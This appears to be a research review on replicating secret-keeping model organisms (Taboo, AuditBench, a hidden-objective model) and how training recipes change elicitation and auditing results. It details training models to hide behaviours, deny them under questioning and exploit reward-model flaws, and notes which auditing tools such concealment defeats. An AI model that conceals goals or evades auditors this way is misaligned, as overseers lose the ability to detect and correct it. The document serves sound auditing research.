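All ten Taboo prefixes failed in validation, and the researchers chose one of them for the main test, apparently because it scored 2.0%. On User Gender, the ten prefixes scored between 44.6% and 88.0%, which gave them a real choice. Anyone who wants to know how well prefilling works on the retrained Taboo models should therefore try more prefixes before accepting 4.33% as the answer.

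Asking for the word in another language succeeded, which suggests that a better attack exists. In that experiment, a model whose word was "gold" seldom refused after a prefilled opening, but in English it often gave a wrong word, such as "secret". Cywiński and colleagues do not say whether this model's training data included chat.

### What survived the change

White-box methods still worked on Taboo when the model was giving hints. Three of the four readouts doubled the auditor's success rate, from 42.1% to about 84–85%.

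This result shows that the retrained models learned their words, even with ten parts chat to one part game in the training data. If a model had not learned "gold", the auditor could not have named the word from its hints and activations 84% of the time. Dilution of the game data therefore doesn't explain the failures on direct prompts. The logit lens can find the words in the models during the game.

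Adding chat to the training data evidently does not disable white-box methods in general. Cywiński and colleagues also added chat for User Gender, and on its direct prompts, where guessing scores 50%, sparse autoencoder descriptions still reached 86.95% and the logit lens 66.15%. Prefilling scored 95.45% and user persona sampling 97.65%.

A likely reason for the difference is where the researchers read the activations. For User Gender, they read them at first-person pronouns in the user's message, such as the "my" in "What is my gender?". The model may represent the user's gender at that word, before it starts on a refusal. For Taboo, they read them at the markers that open the assistant's turn. By then the model has processed the whole request and can prepare a stock refusal without representing the secret word. As far as the published results show, nobody has tested this explanation by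 reading activations from both families at both positions.

Secret Side Constraint also kept its high scores, with 95.89% for prefilling and 96.76% for user persona sampling, but its training data may not have changed. The main text and the footnote describe adding chat only for Taboo and User Gender, whereas an appendix describes it for "each model". The main text is more plausible. The Secret Side Constraint set has 43,092 examples that teach the secret, so ten times as much chat would be about 431,000 examples, and the whole Alpaca dataset has only about 52,000. Training would also have taken about ten times as long as the reported 8 hours on four GPUs. If the data did stay the same, User Gender is the only evidence that prefilling still works after a change in the data mix.

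### Why narrow training data leaves a trace

Research by Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), reported in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, prompted the retraining. They had posted an early account on the AI Alignment Forum on 5 September 2025, nearly four weeks before the first version of the elicitation paper appeared.

Their method compares a fine-tuned model with the model it started from. The researchers run both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. At the middle layer, they subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and average the differences separately for each of the first five token positions. If fine-tuning had changed only how the model handles the subject it was trained on, these averages should contain little of interest.

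The researchers interpreted the difference using the logit lens and Patchscope, which inserts the difference into the model's activations during a word-repetition prompt and records which words the model then predicts. They also steered the model by adding the difference to its activations while it answered unrelated questions. A model trained on false facts about baking produced words such as "Culinary" under Patchscope and drifted into recipes when steered.

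They tested 33 model organisms, built on seven base models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Six were Taboo models with the words "smile", "leaf" and "gold". Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning subject, depending on the type of organism and the base model. An AI agent with these readouts and five questions identified the broad subject for 91% of the organisms. An agent with 50 questions but no readouts did so for 39%. The Taboo models contributed little to this gap, since their responses openly discuss the game and the agents without readouts also did well on them.

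Minder and colleagues regard the trace as a form of overfitting. When every training example concerns the same subject, a model can lower its loss by keeping that subject active all the time. They checked this by removing the trace. If δ̄ is the average difference, the matrix P = δ̄δ̄ᵀ/‖δ̄‖² picks out the part of any activation that lies along it. The researchers replaced that part of the fine-tuned model's activation with the original model's:

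h̃ = P·h_base + (I − P)·h_ft

In three small models trained on false facts, this edit raised the loss on the fine-tuning documents, so the trace had been helping the models predict them. On ordinary web text, the edit lowered the loss in the Qwen and Llama models, as the overfitting account predicts. In Gemma 3 1B, it raised the loss slightly, about as much as editing unrelated directions did. The researchers attribute this to a general drift of that model's activations away from those of the original model, which makes any such replacement disruptive.

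The account fits Taboo well. All of the original Taboo training examples concern one guessing game, so nothing in training penalizes a model for representing "gold" constantly. The markers that open the assistant's turn are the same whatever the user has asked, so a permanent shift toward "gold" would be readable there even when the model was about to refuse. Without the shift, the word should appear only when the model is generating a hint, which is roughly the pattern in the retrained models' scores.

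This is still an inference, however. Minder and colleagues found their traces in the difference between two models, while the elicitation paper applies the logit lens to the fine-tuned model alone. In Minder and colleagues' tests, the differences generally beat a baseline of averages from the fine-tuned model alone. Anyone who has both generations of Taboo models could check whether the added chat data removed the shift by measuring it on unrelated text in each, without retraining.

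### How much unrelated data it takes

Minder and colleagues mixed unrelated web text into the training data to reduce the trace. They kept 40,000 false-fact documents in each set and added 0.1 to 2 times as much text from C4, a large web collection. The base models were Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. The results are averaged over three sets of false facts according to the main text, but five according to the figure's caption.

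| False-fact documents : web text | Effect on the trace |
|---|---|
| 1 : 0.1 | Clear reduction in all three models; down to baseline in Llama |
| 1 : 1 | No agent averages above grade 2 of 5, the grade for naming the broad subject |
| 1 : 2 | Steered text close to baseline in all three models, but some relevant tokens remain in Qwen |

The size of the first step is surprising. Suppose a constant shift of size b toward the subject lowers the loss on relevant examples by gb and raises the loss on every example by kb²/2. If relevant examples make up a share p of the data, the average change in loss is −pgb + kb²/2. This is lowest at b = pg/k, so the shift should shrink in proportion to p. At 1:0.1, p is 0.91, so about 91% of the shift should remain.

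In Llama, practically none of the readable trace did. The calculation probably fails because it assumes the model can learn only a constant shift, whereas a real network can learn to activate the subject when it is relevant to the text. A small amount of unrelated text may be enough to make that the better solution. If Taboo models behave the same way, far fewer than ten parts of chat would have been enough, and most of the change between the two versions would come from the first few hundred chat examples.

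Mixing in unrelated data can also weaken what the model is supposed to learn. Llama lost its trace fastest, but its score for believing the false facts fell too. The other two models showed similar but much smaller losses. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while checking that the model still learns its objective. For the Llama models, a failed readout could mean that the trace had gone or that the model had learned less. On Taboo, the success on hint prompts makes the second explanation less likely.

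The mixing experiment used no Taboo models, and its false facts are beliefs that the models state freely. It used web text at a highest ratio of 1:2, whereas Cywiński and colleagues used chat at 1:10. The experiment supports the direction of the effect, but it cannot be used to predict how many points a Taboo score should fall.

The two papers also disagree slightly about the cause. Cywiński and colleagues worried that having very few training examples could lead to artificial biases. But when Minder and colleagues reduced the number of fine-tuning examples, both the trace and the model's belief in the false facts became weaker. They attribute the problem to examples that all share a subject, however many there are. Training a new secret-keeping model on another 3,000 conversations about "gold" would therefore address the concern about dataset size, but might make the problem of a shared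 subject worse.

### What else changed between the versions

The added chat is the most likely cause of the reversal, but other things changed along with it.

Both versions used the secret words "gold" and "moon", but the third word changed from "cloud" to "flag". After retraining, the logit lens on direct prompts averaged 4.13% across the three words, or 12.4% in total. Even if "flag" scored zero, "gold" and "moon" averaged no more than 6.2%, so the two shared words also scored low. The high score before retraining could be partly due to "cloud", although one word in three can contribute at most 33 points to the average.

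The second version also describes a validator that checks whether the hints in the generated data are sufficient to identify the word. The first version does not mention this check. Either the researchers had done it all along and only now reported it, or they filtered or regenerated the conversations. Clearer hints would mainly affect the scores on hint prompts. They probably wouldn't make a word less readable during a refusal, though a different set of conversations could change how the model stores it.

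Less obviously, the extra data also makes training longer. The listed hyperparameters are the same in both versions, including three passes through the data and a batch size of 32. With 450 examples, this gives about 42 updates to the adapter. Adding 3,000 chat examples raises the number to about 323, almost eight times as many, and reduces the hint conversations in each batch from 21 to about three. Either change could affect how the model stores its word, even if the subject of the extra data made no difference.

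The number of added chat examples is uncertain. Cywiński and colleagues report ten times as many samples in the main text, which gives 3,000, but ten times as many turns in the appendix. The two Taboo conversations they print have four user turns each, while an Alpaca example has one. If four is typical, ten times as many turns comes to about 12,000 chat examples and nearly 1,200 updates. Someone who reconstructs the recipe from the paper could therefore get the number of chat examples, its most important part, wrong by a factor of four.

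Retraining each model also introduced chance variation. This variation is unlikely to explain the whole change, because "gold" and "moon" would both have had to become unreadable by chance, but it could easily account for a few points in either direction.

The choice of layer may also explain part of the change. Cywiński and colleagues chose layer 32 for Taboo by trial but do not say on which generation of models. If they used the first, the best layer may be different for later models. The 84% on hint prompts suggests that layer 32 still works when the model is using its secret word, so this is probably a minor factor.

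The footnote's explanation remains the most plausible, mainly because Minder and colleagues had found this kind of trace in many model organisms and had weakened it with the same remedy. However, the two papers are not independent, since Neel Nanda is an author of both and Cywiński and colleagues thank Julian Minder for discussions and feedback. Comparing these two versions alone also can't establish how many points of the change are due to the chat data.

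The reversal also complicates comparisons with later methods. Karvonen and colleagues compared their method's 21% on Taboo with the logit lens's 4% in the second version. If the models they tested had no chat in their training data, their method had an easier target than the logit lens did.

Taboo models trained on other mixes have already been published. EvilScript's *Taboo organism* offers a Gemma 3 12B model that hides the word "flag". FriendliAI hosts a description of another Taboo model from the same developer. This description lists one pass through the data, a scaling constant of 16 instead of 32, and ordinary chat from a different dataset at a ratio of 1:1. Both descriptions present the secret word as recoverable from the model's activations, but this is a statement of purpose, not a measured success rate. Because the base model, chat source, ratio and training length all differ,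 comparing these models with the originals could not isolate the effect of any one change.

### A clean test of the data mix

A clean test would vary only the amount of chat. Taboo is small enough to make this practical. The replicator would use all four words from the two versions ("gold", "moon", "cloud" and "flag"), freeze one set of 450 game examples for each word, and train five seeds per word under every condition below.

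| Condition | Training data | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| No chat | The 450 game examples | The starting point |
| Chat at 1, 3 and 10 turns per game turn | The same 450, plus Alpaca | Whether readability falls as chat is added, and how soon |
| Longer training | The same 450 alone, with as many updates as the 10-turn condition | Whether more updates have the same effect without any chat |
| More of the same | The same 450, plus new conversations about the same word, with as many turns as the 10-turn chat | Whether extra data helps only when it is unrelated |

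The published comparison lacks the last two conditions. Adding data at a fixed batch size means either more updates or fewer passes through the game examples, so no single control can hold both constant. Longer training controls for the additional updates but requires many more passes through the game examples. The final condition is relevant to the disagreement about small datasets because its dataset is large but still narrow.

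The chat sets should be nested, with the 10-turn set containing the 3-turn set, which in turn contains the 1-turn set. Otherwise each ratio would also use a different sample of chat. Each seed should give the same initial adapter weights in every condition, so that the replicator can compare conditions within a seed. If the 1-turn condition already shows most of the drop, a ratio of 0.1 would be worth adding, given how steep the first step was in the false-fact models.

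For each model, the replicator would record the auditor's success on hint prompts and direct prompts. They would also take two measurements that need no auditor. The first is the rank of the secret word in the logit lens readout on direct prompts, which would show whether a failure came from the activations or the auditor. The second is the average activation difference on unrelated web text, measured as Minder and colleagues did.

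If the footnote is right, the activation difference and the word's rank on direct prompts should both decline as chat increases, while success on hint prompts stays roughly level. If the models with longer training and no chat also become unreadable, the number of updates is at least partly responsible. If success on hint prompts falls too, the chat is interfering with the learning of the word, as it seems to have done with Llama's false facts. And if five models with the same word and mix range from readable to unreadable, the original comparison of one run against another cannot support a conclusion about the chat.

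The four chat levels would take about 63 GPU-hours for 80 models, assuming that run time grows with the number of turns from the reported 10.5 minutes without chat. The two control conditions would add 40 models and about 77 hours. The total of 140 GPU-hours is moderate, at less than half of what ten seeds of Secret Side Constraint would need, not counting scoring. A replicator with less compute could drop "cloud" and "flag", which would halve the GPU-hours and still repeat the change on the two words that both versions share.

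## Changing the training method, hyperparameters or base model

Changing the training method can change an elicitation result, as adding chat to the training data did for Taboo. The best evidence comes from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which trained 56 models, one for each combination of 14 hidden behaviours and four training recipes. The secrets are habits rather than words, such as flattering users, arguing against AI regulation, or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. All 56 models start from Llama 3.3 70B and play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4.

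### Two ways to implant a behaviour and two ways to hide it

Half the models learned their behaviour from demonstrations. The researchers gave a version of Claude Sonnet a system prompt (standing instructions at the start of a conversation) that told it to show the behaviour and deny having it. Another Claude model then held 3,000 short conversations with it, some of which clearly called for the behaviour while others were borderline. A further 3,000 conversations opened with ordinary messages from UltraChat, a public dataset. Llama learned to imitate Sonnet's replies.

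The other half learned from documents. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a made-up story, containing about ten specific facts, in which researchers discover the behaviour in PRISM-4. A smaller Claude model turned the story into 40,000 documents. Training on these teaches a model that PRISM-4 has the behaviour, and the model then shows the behaviour when it plays PRISM-4.

At this stage, the document-trained models still disclosed their hidden behaviours on about 51% of the test prompts that asked about them, and the demonstration-trained models did so on about 9%. A second stage of training then trained the models not to disclose these behaviours.

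For the second stage, a Claude model tried to make the system-prompted Claude Sonnet confess, using direct questions, role-play and tricks. The researchers ran each attack twice, once with prefilled answers and once without, so the finished models had practised resisting one of the elicitation methods that the benchmark later tests. A classifier scored each reply from 1 to 10 for how much it confessed. The researchers used these conversations in two ways:

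- In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they rewrote every reply that scored 7 or more to remove the admission, and Llama learned to imitate the cleaned conversations.
- In KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization), they kept pairs in which one reply confessed (a score of at least 6) and a filtered reply did not (at most 3). Llama learned to favour the second and avoid the first.

KTO compares the model being trained with a frozen copy of itself. Let r be the log of the ratio between the probabilities the two models assign to a reply, and z an estimate of how far the model has drifted from the copy on average. Leaving out weighting constants, the loss is 1 − σ(β(r − z)) for a good reply and 1 − σ(β(z − r)) for a bad one, where σ is the logistic function and β sets how sharply the loss responds. SFT only raises the probability of good replies, while KTO also lowers the probability of confessions, which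 may be why models trained with it hide behaviours better. In both methods, the researchers added 1,000 demonstrations of the behaviour to keep the model from losing it.

Anyone who repeats a two-stage recipe has to know how the second stage builds on the first. Training can continue with the same adapter, or it can freeze that adapter and add another. If there are two, their effects add up:

W + (α/r)(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂)

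Together, the two adapters of rank r equal a single adapter of rank 2r. Keeping them separate lets a replicator switch off the concealment or retrain only that part with a new seed. However, the second adapter learned its corrections on top of the first, so combining it with a first-stage adapter from another seed pairs two adapters that were not trained together.

### Results by recipe

The auditor is an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It chats with the model for up to a set number of turns, then makes up to ten guesses, and it succeeds if another model judges that any of them describes the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times per model in each of 13 set-ups. In the default set-up the agent could only chat, and each of the other 12 added one tool. Its success rates are not comparable with those for Taboo because it can converse freely and make several guesses.

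Five of the tools are white-box: the logit lens, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles (models that answer questions about another model's activations) and two kinds of steering, one that pushes the activations toward honesty and one that pushes them toward the state that a prefilled confession produces. Three "scaffolded" black-box tools were the most successful. In these, a helper model writes up to 100 varied inputs at a time for prefilling, user persona sampling or text completion (having the model continue raw text without any chat format).

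| | SFT against confession | KTO against confession |
|---|---|---|
| **Document-trained** | Average success across tools 51.3%. White-box tools average 46.9%, the default agent 40.2%. Scaffolded text completion reaches 86.6%. | White-box tools average 3.5 points below the default agent. Scaffolded text completion reaches 82.6%. |
| **Demonstration-trained** | White-box tools and the default agent both score about 34%. | Average success across tools 22.2%. White-box tools average 3.8 points below the default agent. Of 12 tools, 9 score below it, and none beats it by more than 2.1 points. |

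Researchers who tested only the first recipe would conclude that white-box tools help and that text completion nearly solves the problem. If they had tested only the last recipe, they would conclude that almost nothing beats a plain conversation. Each conclusion would be true of the models tested but would not generalize. Most published rankings, including those for Taboo and User Gender, come from one recipe per kind of secret, so they may not generalize either.

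Some of the pattern makes sense given how the models were trained. Text completion prompts a model to write documents, and the document-trained models have seen 40,000 documents about their own behaviour. Text completion's overall success rate of 58.0% implies an average of only about 31% on the demonstration-trained models. Switching from SFT to KTO lowered its success rate by four points on the document-trained models, while the white-box average went from 6.7 points above the default agent to 3.5 below. So changing how a model learns to conceal can have little effect on one method but change whether another beats the default agent.

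Some orderings held across training recipes. Honesty steering hurt performance on all four, and scaffolded black-box tools beat white-box tools even where white-box tools did best. The ordering also depends on the behaviour being investigated. With Petri, a tool that runs automated test conversations and summarizes them for the agent, the agent identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for the default agent. For a model preoccupied with animal welfare, the agent with Petri succeeded in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for the default agent.

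### How much weight the white-box comparison can bear

White-box tools do worse on average than the default agent on KTO-trained models, partly because honesty steering pulls down the average. Honesty steering scored 22.3% overall, against the default agent's 35.5%, and was 11 points below the default agent on the document-trained models with SFT. If the rest of its deficit was spread evenly over the other three recipes, it was about 14 points behind on each. The other four white-box tools would then average only about one point below the default agent on KTO-trained models, so they would no longer help but would do little harm.

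The researchers also tuned the white-box tools only on SFT-trained models. They chose the steering strengths and the thresholds for filtering noisy output using 12 models, which covered six behaviours and both ways of implanting them. The main results cover all 14 behaviours, including those six. The results may therefore somewhat overstate how well the tools work on SFT-trained models and understate how well they work on KTO-trained ones. Tuning the tools again on a few KTO-trained models would show how much of the difference comes from the tuning.

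The count of 9 tools out of 12 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all 12 comparisons use the same default runs. If the default agent was lucky in those runs, many tools would fall below it at once. Each set-up had 224 runs per recipe (14 models with 16 runs each), so a margin of 2.1 points is about five successful runs.

### What one model per combination can establish

A model's success rate with a given tool has several sources:

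success = average + behaviour + recipe + (behaviour × recipe) + training run + scoring noise

The fourth term is included because a recipe may suit some behaviours better than others. Running the agent sixteen times reduces the scoring noise but not the variation between training runs. With one model per combination, the fourth and fifth terms always appear together, so nobody can tell whether a model is hard to audit because of its recipe or its seed. If the KTO-trained flattery model resisted every tool, another trained the same way with a different seed might not.

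Averages over the 14 behaviours are much more reliable. Suppose that retraining with a new seed changed a model's success rate with a standard deviation of 20 points (a hypothetical figure, and a large one). An average over 14 independent models would then have a standard deviation of 20/√14, or about 5.3 points, and the difference between two such averages would have a standard deviation of about 7.6 points. The gap between the easiest and hardest recipes is 29.1 points, so chance in training is unlikely to explain it. An effect of three or four points would be much less certain, though comparing two tools on the same models cancels some of the variation between runs.

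The 56 models may not be fully independent either. If the SFT and KTO versions of each behaviour started from the same first-stage model, as the two-stage design suggests, the 56 models come from only 28 first-stage runs, and one unlucky run would affect two models.

It is also hard to say which part of a recipe matters. The document-trained models differ from the others in the form of their data, its amount (40,000 documents against 6,000 conversations) and the model that wrote it. Half the demonstration conversations start from ordinary messages, whereas all the generated documents concern PRISM-4 and its behaviour. Given what Minder and colleagues found about narrow data, the mix alone could account for part of the difference. Adding ordinary text to the documents in a 1:1 ratio would test this.

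The strength of the behaviour could matter too, because weaker behaviour is harder to notice. Sheshadri and colleagues confirmed that all 56 AuditBench models showed their behaviour more than untuned Llama did, but models that pass this test can still differ in strength. They also scored strength from 1 to 10, so someone could use those scores to check whether the models that are harder to audit are simply the ones with weaker behaviour.

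### Two versions of the benchmark

AuditBench has two generations of KTO-trained models. After the first experiments, the researchers scanned 11,060 transcripts of the agent's investigations for unplanned behaviour. In 20.3% of them, the model had continued past the end of its reply and invented the user's next message. All but five of the 2,240 affected transcripts came from KTO-trained models. Because of a bug, the reply marked as good in an average of 11.2% of the KTO training pairs was really a user's message, so the models had learned to write such messages.

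The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. In the worst-affected model, the share of replies with an invented user message fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the few remaining cases were false positives.

The summary that Sheshadri and colleagues posted in March 2026 predates this correction and gives the default agent's success rate as about 37%, compared with 35.5% in the revised paper. If the SFT-trained models scored the same both times, the rate on KTO-trained models must have fallen by about three points. The bug may have made the original models slightly easier to audit with user persona sampling, since they had learned to write user messages. Ordinary variation between runs could equally explain a change this size.

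Both versions report that document-trained models are easier to audit than demonstration-trained ones, and that KTO makes auditing harder than SFT does. This is the closest result so far to a replication of a training recipe's effect on elicitation, but it is only partial because the SFT-trained models did not need retraining and the KTO training data changed along with the weights.

Some results also changed for reasons other than retraining. For the document-trained model with SFT that opposes AI regulation, the default agent's score went from 0% to 1 run in 16. The number of behaviours on which prefill steering beat the default agent rose from six to eight, apparently on the same SFT-trained models. Counting the behaviours on which a tool beats the default agent is therefore a rather unstable way to rank tools.

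Both versions of the paper demonstrate sparse autoencoders on the model that opposes AI regulation, but the March text describes a KTO-trained model and the revised paper an SFT-trained one. The SFT-trained model is the better starting point for a replication, because the revised paper reports little or no benefit from white-box tools after KTO.

### Hyperparameters

No published study appears to vary the learning rate, adapter rank, number of passes through the data or amount of concealment training one at a time and report elicitation success for each setting. AuditBench includes several sweeps, but only over the settings of its auditing tools.

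The existing Taboo recipes differ in rank, number of passes and number of refusals, but also in their data and, in some cases, their base model, so comparing them does not show the effect of any single setting.

Even a clean test of adapter rank needs a decision about the scaling constant α. With Adam, the usual optimizer, the first update changes each entry of B by about the learning rate η, however large the gradient is. For a single example with input activations x, the resulting change in each of the layer's outputs has a size of about

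(α/r) · η · Σⱼ |(Ax)ⱼ|

The sum has r terms, so it grows with the rank and cancels the division by r. The size of the first step therefore depends on η and α but hardly on r, and halving α has about the same initial effect as halving the learning rate. A replicator who doubles both the rank and α, to keep α/r constant, in effect also raises the learning rate. This relation no longer holds later in training, because A starts to change.

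More training passes would probably make direct questions less effective, because the model would become more likely to refuse. It is much less clear whether they would also make the secret harder to read from the activations, since they could just as well make it easier.

AuditBench comes closest to testing the effect of the amount of concealment training. KTO (with the original, faulty data) cut the document-trained models' confession rate to about 2%, and SFT cut it less. Because SFT and KTO are different methods, this does not show what twice as many refusals would do. A hyperparameter may also change the spread between seeds, as the learning rate did in one of Alderete and colleagues' set-ups.

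A replicator could test the effect of refusal training directly on Taboo by training models with 0, 50, 150 and 450 refusals. Each training set would also contain the same 300 hint conversations and enough ordinary chat to keep the number of updates constant. Three words and three seeds per word at each level would require 36 models. At the reported speed of 10.5 minutes for 450 examples, training them all on 750 examples each would take about 10 or 11 hours, or several times that with the full amount of chat in the October recipe. If success on direct prompts falls steadily as refusals increase, published scores partly reflect how much refusal training the models received.

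### Other base models

AuditBench repeats its training on a second, smaller base model, Qwen 3 14B, with the same methods and data. The resulting models also show their trained behaviours and rarely confess to them, so the training recipe works on a second base model. The main tool results come from Llama alone, however, and AuditBench warns that the tools may perform differently on other models. The March summary calls the second base model Qwen3-32B, so anyone replicating the work should check which base model the adapter files name.

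Testing another base model would take more than swapping the weights. The helper models in the black-box tools can attack any chat model, but a sparse autoencoder or activation oracle works only with the network it was trained for. AuditBench relies on sparse autoencoders that Goodfire trained for Llama 3.3 70B. If the replacement autoencoder for Qwen were worse, a lower score would be weak evidence against the method.

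The same difficulty affects the third-party Taboo models trained on Gemma 3, the successor to Gemma 2. One of them reuses the original researchers' refusal data. Its published checks cover three hints, three unrelated questions and whether the model keeps its word secret. They show that the model can play the game but do not measure how well any method recovers the word.

A replicator who changes the base model also can't assume the same layer number will work. Layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B is about three quarters of the way through its 42 layers. The same relative depth in the 48-layer Gemma 3 12B is near layer 37, but the best layer could be elsewhere. It makes sense to choose the layer on a few models with other secret words, then keep it fixed for the main test.

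### Rebuilding the hidden-objective model

One model organism with a hidden goal has been rebuilt on a different base model. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained the original to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a language model's replies during training. It learned, for example, that reward models supposedly give recipes higher scores for including chocolate, whether or not users want it. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with it, and three succeeded. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B and released it with its training data.

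The recipe has three stages. The model first reads synthetic documents that describe the supposed flaws. It then learns to exploit some of them through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse replies. Finally, it learns to resist questions about its goal. The training counts as successful if the model also exploits flaws it read about but was never rewarded for exploiting in the second stage, which would suggest a general goal rather than a list of habits.

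*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* reports that the rebuilt model passes this test and withstands black-box attempts to expose its hidden goal. This supports the claim that the recipe can produce such a goal in more than one base model. The paper does not replicate the human teams' success. Those teams already know the answer, so a replication would need new teams or automated agents working under the same rules.

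The documents may also have made the model easier to audit. They openly discuss AI systems that pursue high scores from reward models, and the original team acknowledged that this was plausibly important for all of its auditing methods. AuditBench's results are consistent with this, since its document-trained models were much easier to audit than the others. Methods that worked in the original game might fail on a version of the model that learned its goal without such documents.

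The release includes an adapter from each stage, so researchers can trace when a feature appears. *When Are Concealment Features Learned* uses the adapters to track four of the 43 sparse autoencoder features that an earlier analysis found to be more active when the model conceals something. One of the four is absent from untuned Llama, so training must have produced it. But all three adapters come from a single training sequence, so it is still unknown whether another seed would produce the same feature at the same stage. Finding out would require repeating all three stages.

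## Checking the retrained models and fixing the elicitation method

Suppose a replicator retrains a Taboo model on "gold", applies a published method and gets a much lower success rate. The method may work only on the weights its developers had. But the new model may not have learned the word, or the word may be harder to elicit from it than from the original. A high score can mislead too, because every method looks good on a model that reveals its word when asked directly.

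Before any elicitation, the replicator should run a few checks on the retrained model that can distinguish between most of these explanations. The first check must be whether the model learned its secret, because a model that never learned it will pass any test of concealment.

### Whether the model learned its secret

An internalization check gives the model a task it can do well only by using the secret. For Taboo, Cywiński and colleagues asked each model to think of a word and give one obvious hint. They collected 1,000 hints, then gave GPT-4 the right word and had it rate, from 0 to 100, how clearly each hint pointed to that word. For User Gender, they asked 400 questions, each with two possible answers, only one of which fitted the user's gender. For Secret Side Constraint, they combined 20 instructions that were not used in training with 10 ordinary questions and rated how well the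 replies followed the instructions.

They compared each score with two others. The untuned base model shows what a model scores without the secret. The same base model with the secret stated in its prompt shows roughly the best score to expect. The trained models scored far above the first and close to the second, but the paper gives these scores only in charts, so a replicator has to measure both comparison points again. A simple way to combine them is

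internalization = (s − b) / (c − b)

where s is the retrained model's score, b the base model's and c the score with the secret in the prompt. If b is 10, c is 90 and s is 74 (invented figures), the model has closed 80% of the gap. Subtracting b matters most for Secret Side Constraint, because untuned Llama can already decode some Base64.

The Taboo check can miss a model that has learned the wrong word. The secret word never appears in the training data, so a model might learn a related word such as "medal" instead of "gold", and a judge looking for "gold" could still rate its hints fairly high. An elicitation method that returned "medal" would be correct about the model, but the benchmark would count it as wrong. A replicator can catch this by asking a judge who hasn't been told the word to guess it from each hint, then looking at the most common guess.

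AuditBench's strength scores serve the same purpose. Sheshadri and colleagues based them on 50 scenarios per model in which the hidden behaviour should appear, but they did not include an upper reference point, such as Llama with the behaviour described in its prompt.

### Whether the model hides it

A concealment check consists of asking the model for its secret directly, using questions that were not in the training data, because the model may have learned to refuse only the phrasings it saw. The elicitation paper's baseline on direct prompts serves this purpose. An auditor given only the replies named the Taboo word 1.1% of the time and the user's gender 50.45% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

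These figures measure how often an auditor could guess the secret, not how often the model admitted it, and the difference matters when there are only two possible answers. If a User Gender model named the gender in 10% of its replies and the auditor guessed on the rest, the auditor would score only 55%, or 5 points above chance. Counting admissions would show the full 10%.

Sheshadri and colleagues use a classifier that marks a reply as a confession only if it states the hidden behaviour, so a flattering reply from the flattery model does not count. However, some of their test prompts come with a prefilled opening. If a study is also testing prefilling as an elicitation method, a concealment check that includes prefilling partly measures the result the study is meant to explain. In that case it is better to use plain questions for the check and keep prefilling for the elicitation test.

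Direct questions about a secret can also miss a shortcut that reveals it. *Believe It or Not* (2025) examined models that had learned false facts from synthetic documents. Asking them whether they held any surprising beliefs often revealed the false fact, because of quirks in those documents. The paper advises builders to look for such shortcuts and to stop the model that writes the documents from calling the facts surprising. Retraining with a new seed would not remove this weakness, since every run uses the same documents.

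### General ability and the untuned base model

A model can learn its secret and hide it but still be a poor test case if training has damaged it in other ways. Wang and colleagues argue that we can learn little about capable models from an organism that has lost its general chat ability. Their survey of earlier work lists a measurement of the target behaviour for the elicitation paper, but none of general chat ability. Retrained Taboo models could therefore differ from the originals in ways that nobody has recorded.

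AuditBench includes a partial check of its retrained models. After correcting the faulty KTO data, Sheshadri and colleagues tested three of these models on four instruction-following benchmarks, where the models kept 95.4% of the base model's performance on average. Comparing them with the base model also revealed invented facts about PRISM-4, such as a parameter count, and some tangents. Three of 56 models is a small sample, and all three were trained on documents and then with KTO. Reading a few dozen ordinary conversations with each new model before scoring it takes little time, and might have exposed the data fault before the experiments began.

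The last check applies the elicitation method, with the same settings, to the untuned base model. Cywiński and colleagues ran this control with white-box methods on Secret Side Constraint and User Gender as well as Taboo, with these scores on ordinary prompts:

| Readout given to the auditor | Secret Side Constraint, trained model | Secret Side Constraint, base model | User Gender, trained model | User Gender, base model |
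|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7 | 23.7 | 51.8 | 51.8 |
| Logit lens | 18.5 | 13.3 | 68.2 | 51.5 |
| Activation-token similarity | 48.8 | 27.4 | 55.7 | 49.3 |
| Sparse autoencoder descriptions | 19.9 | 6.0 | 85.4 | 50.0 |
| Sparse autoencoder tokens | 35.0 | 14.2 | 57.6 | 42.4 |

The logit lens results on Secret Side Constraint show why a replicator needs both comparisons. The auditor does better with the trained model's readout than with the base model's, so the trained model's readout probably carries some information about the instruction. But the auditor does better still with no readout, so the method does not help this auditor.

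For black-box methods, the control helps distinguish elicited secrets from default answers. If the base model tends to complete a prefilled sentence about the user's gender with "female", prefilling will look excellent on the female model and poor on the male one. The published figures average over both models, which cancels most of this bias. Someone who retrains only the female model needs the base model's answers to detect it.

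*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses the base model as a control within its method. It groups a Taboo model's activations on 500 game transcripts into regions, runs the base model on the same transcripts, and keeps only the regions that contain none of the base model's activations. It then lists the vocabulary items closest to each remaining region. It tested 21 Taboo models, each with its own secret word. In 17 of them, at least one region had the secret word among its four closest items, and in 12 the word ranked first. An auditor would still have to work out which region points to the secret word, so these counts are not elicitation success rates.

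### Which runs count

Some retrained models will fail a check. The replicator can legitimately drop these runs if they set the rule for dropping them before seeing any elicitation results and report how many they dropped.

In an invented example with ten runs, two fail the internalization check. The elicitation method reveals the secret in five of the eight that pass and in neither of the two that fail.

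| Runs counted | Success rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| The eight that learned the secret | 5/8 = 62.5% | How often does the method work on a model that holds the secret? |
| All ten | 5/10 = 50% | How often does training a model this way and applying the method reveal the secret? |

The 62.5% figure is right for a claim about the method, but someone planning to use the whole procedure needs the 50% figure. Both are worth publishing, along with the fact that two of the ten training runs failed.

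Dropping runs because elicitation failed answers neither question. If the replicator discards the three failures among the eight runs, the success rate becomes 100%, as it would for any method that worked at least once. Few people would do this openly, but a replicator might take a low score as a sign that training went wrong and try another seed. If each run has a 62.5% chance of success, allowing every failure one replacement raises the expected rate to about 86%.

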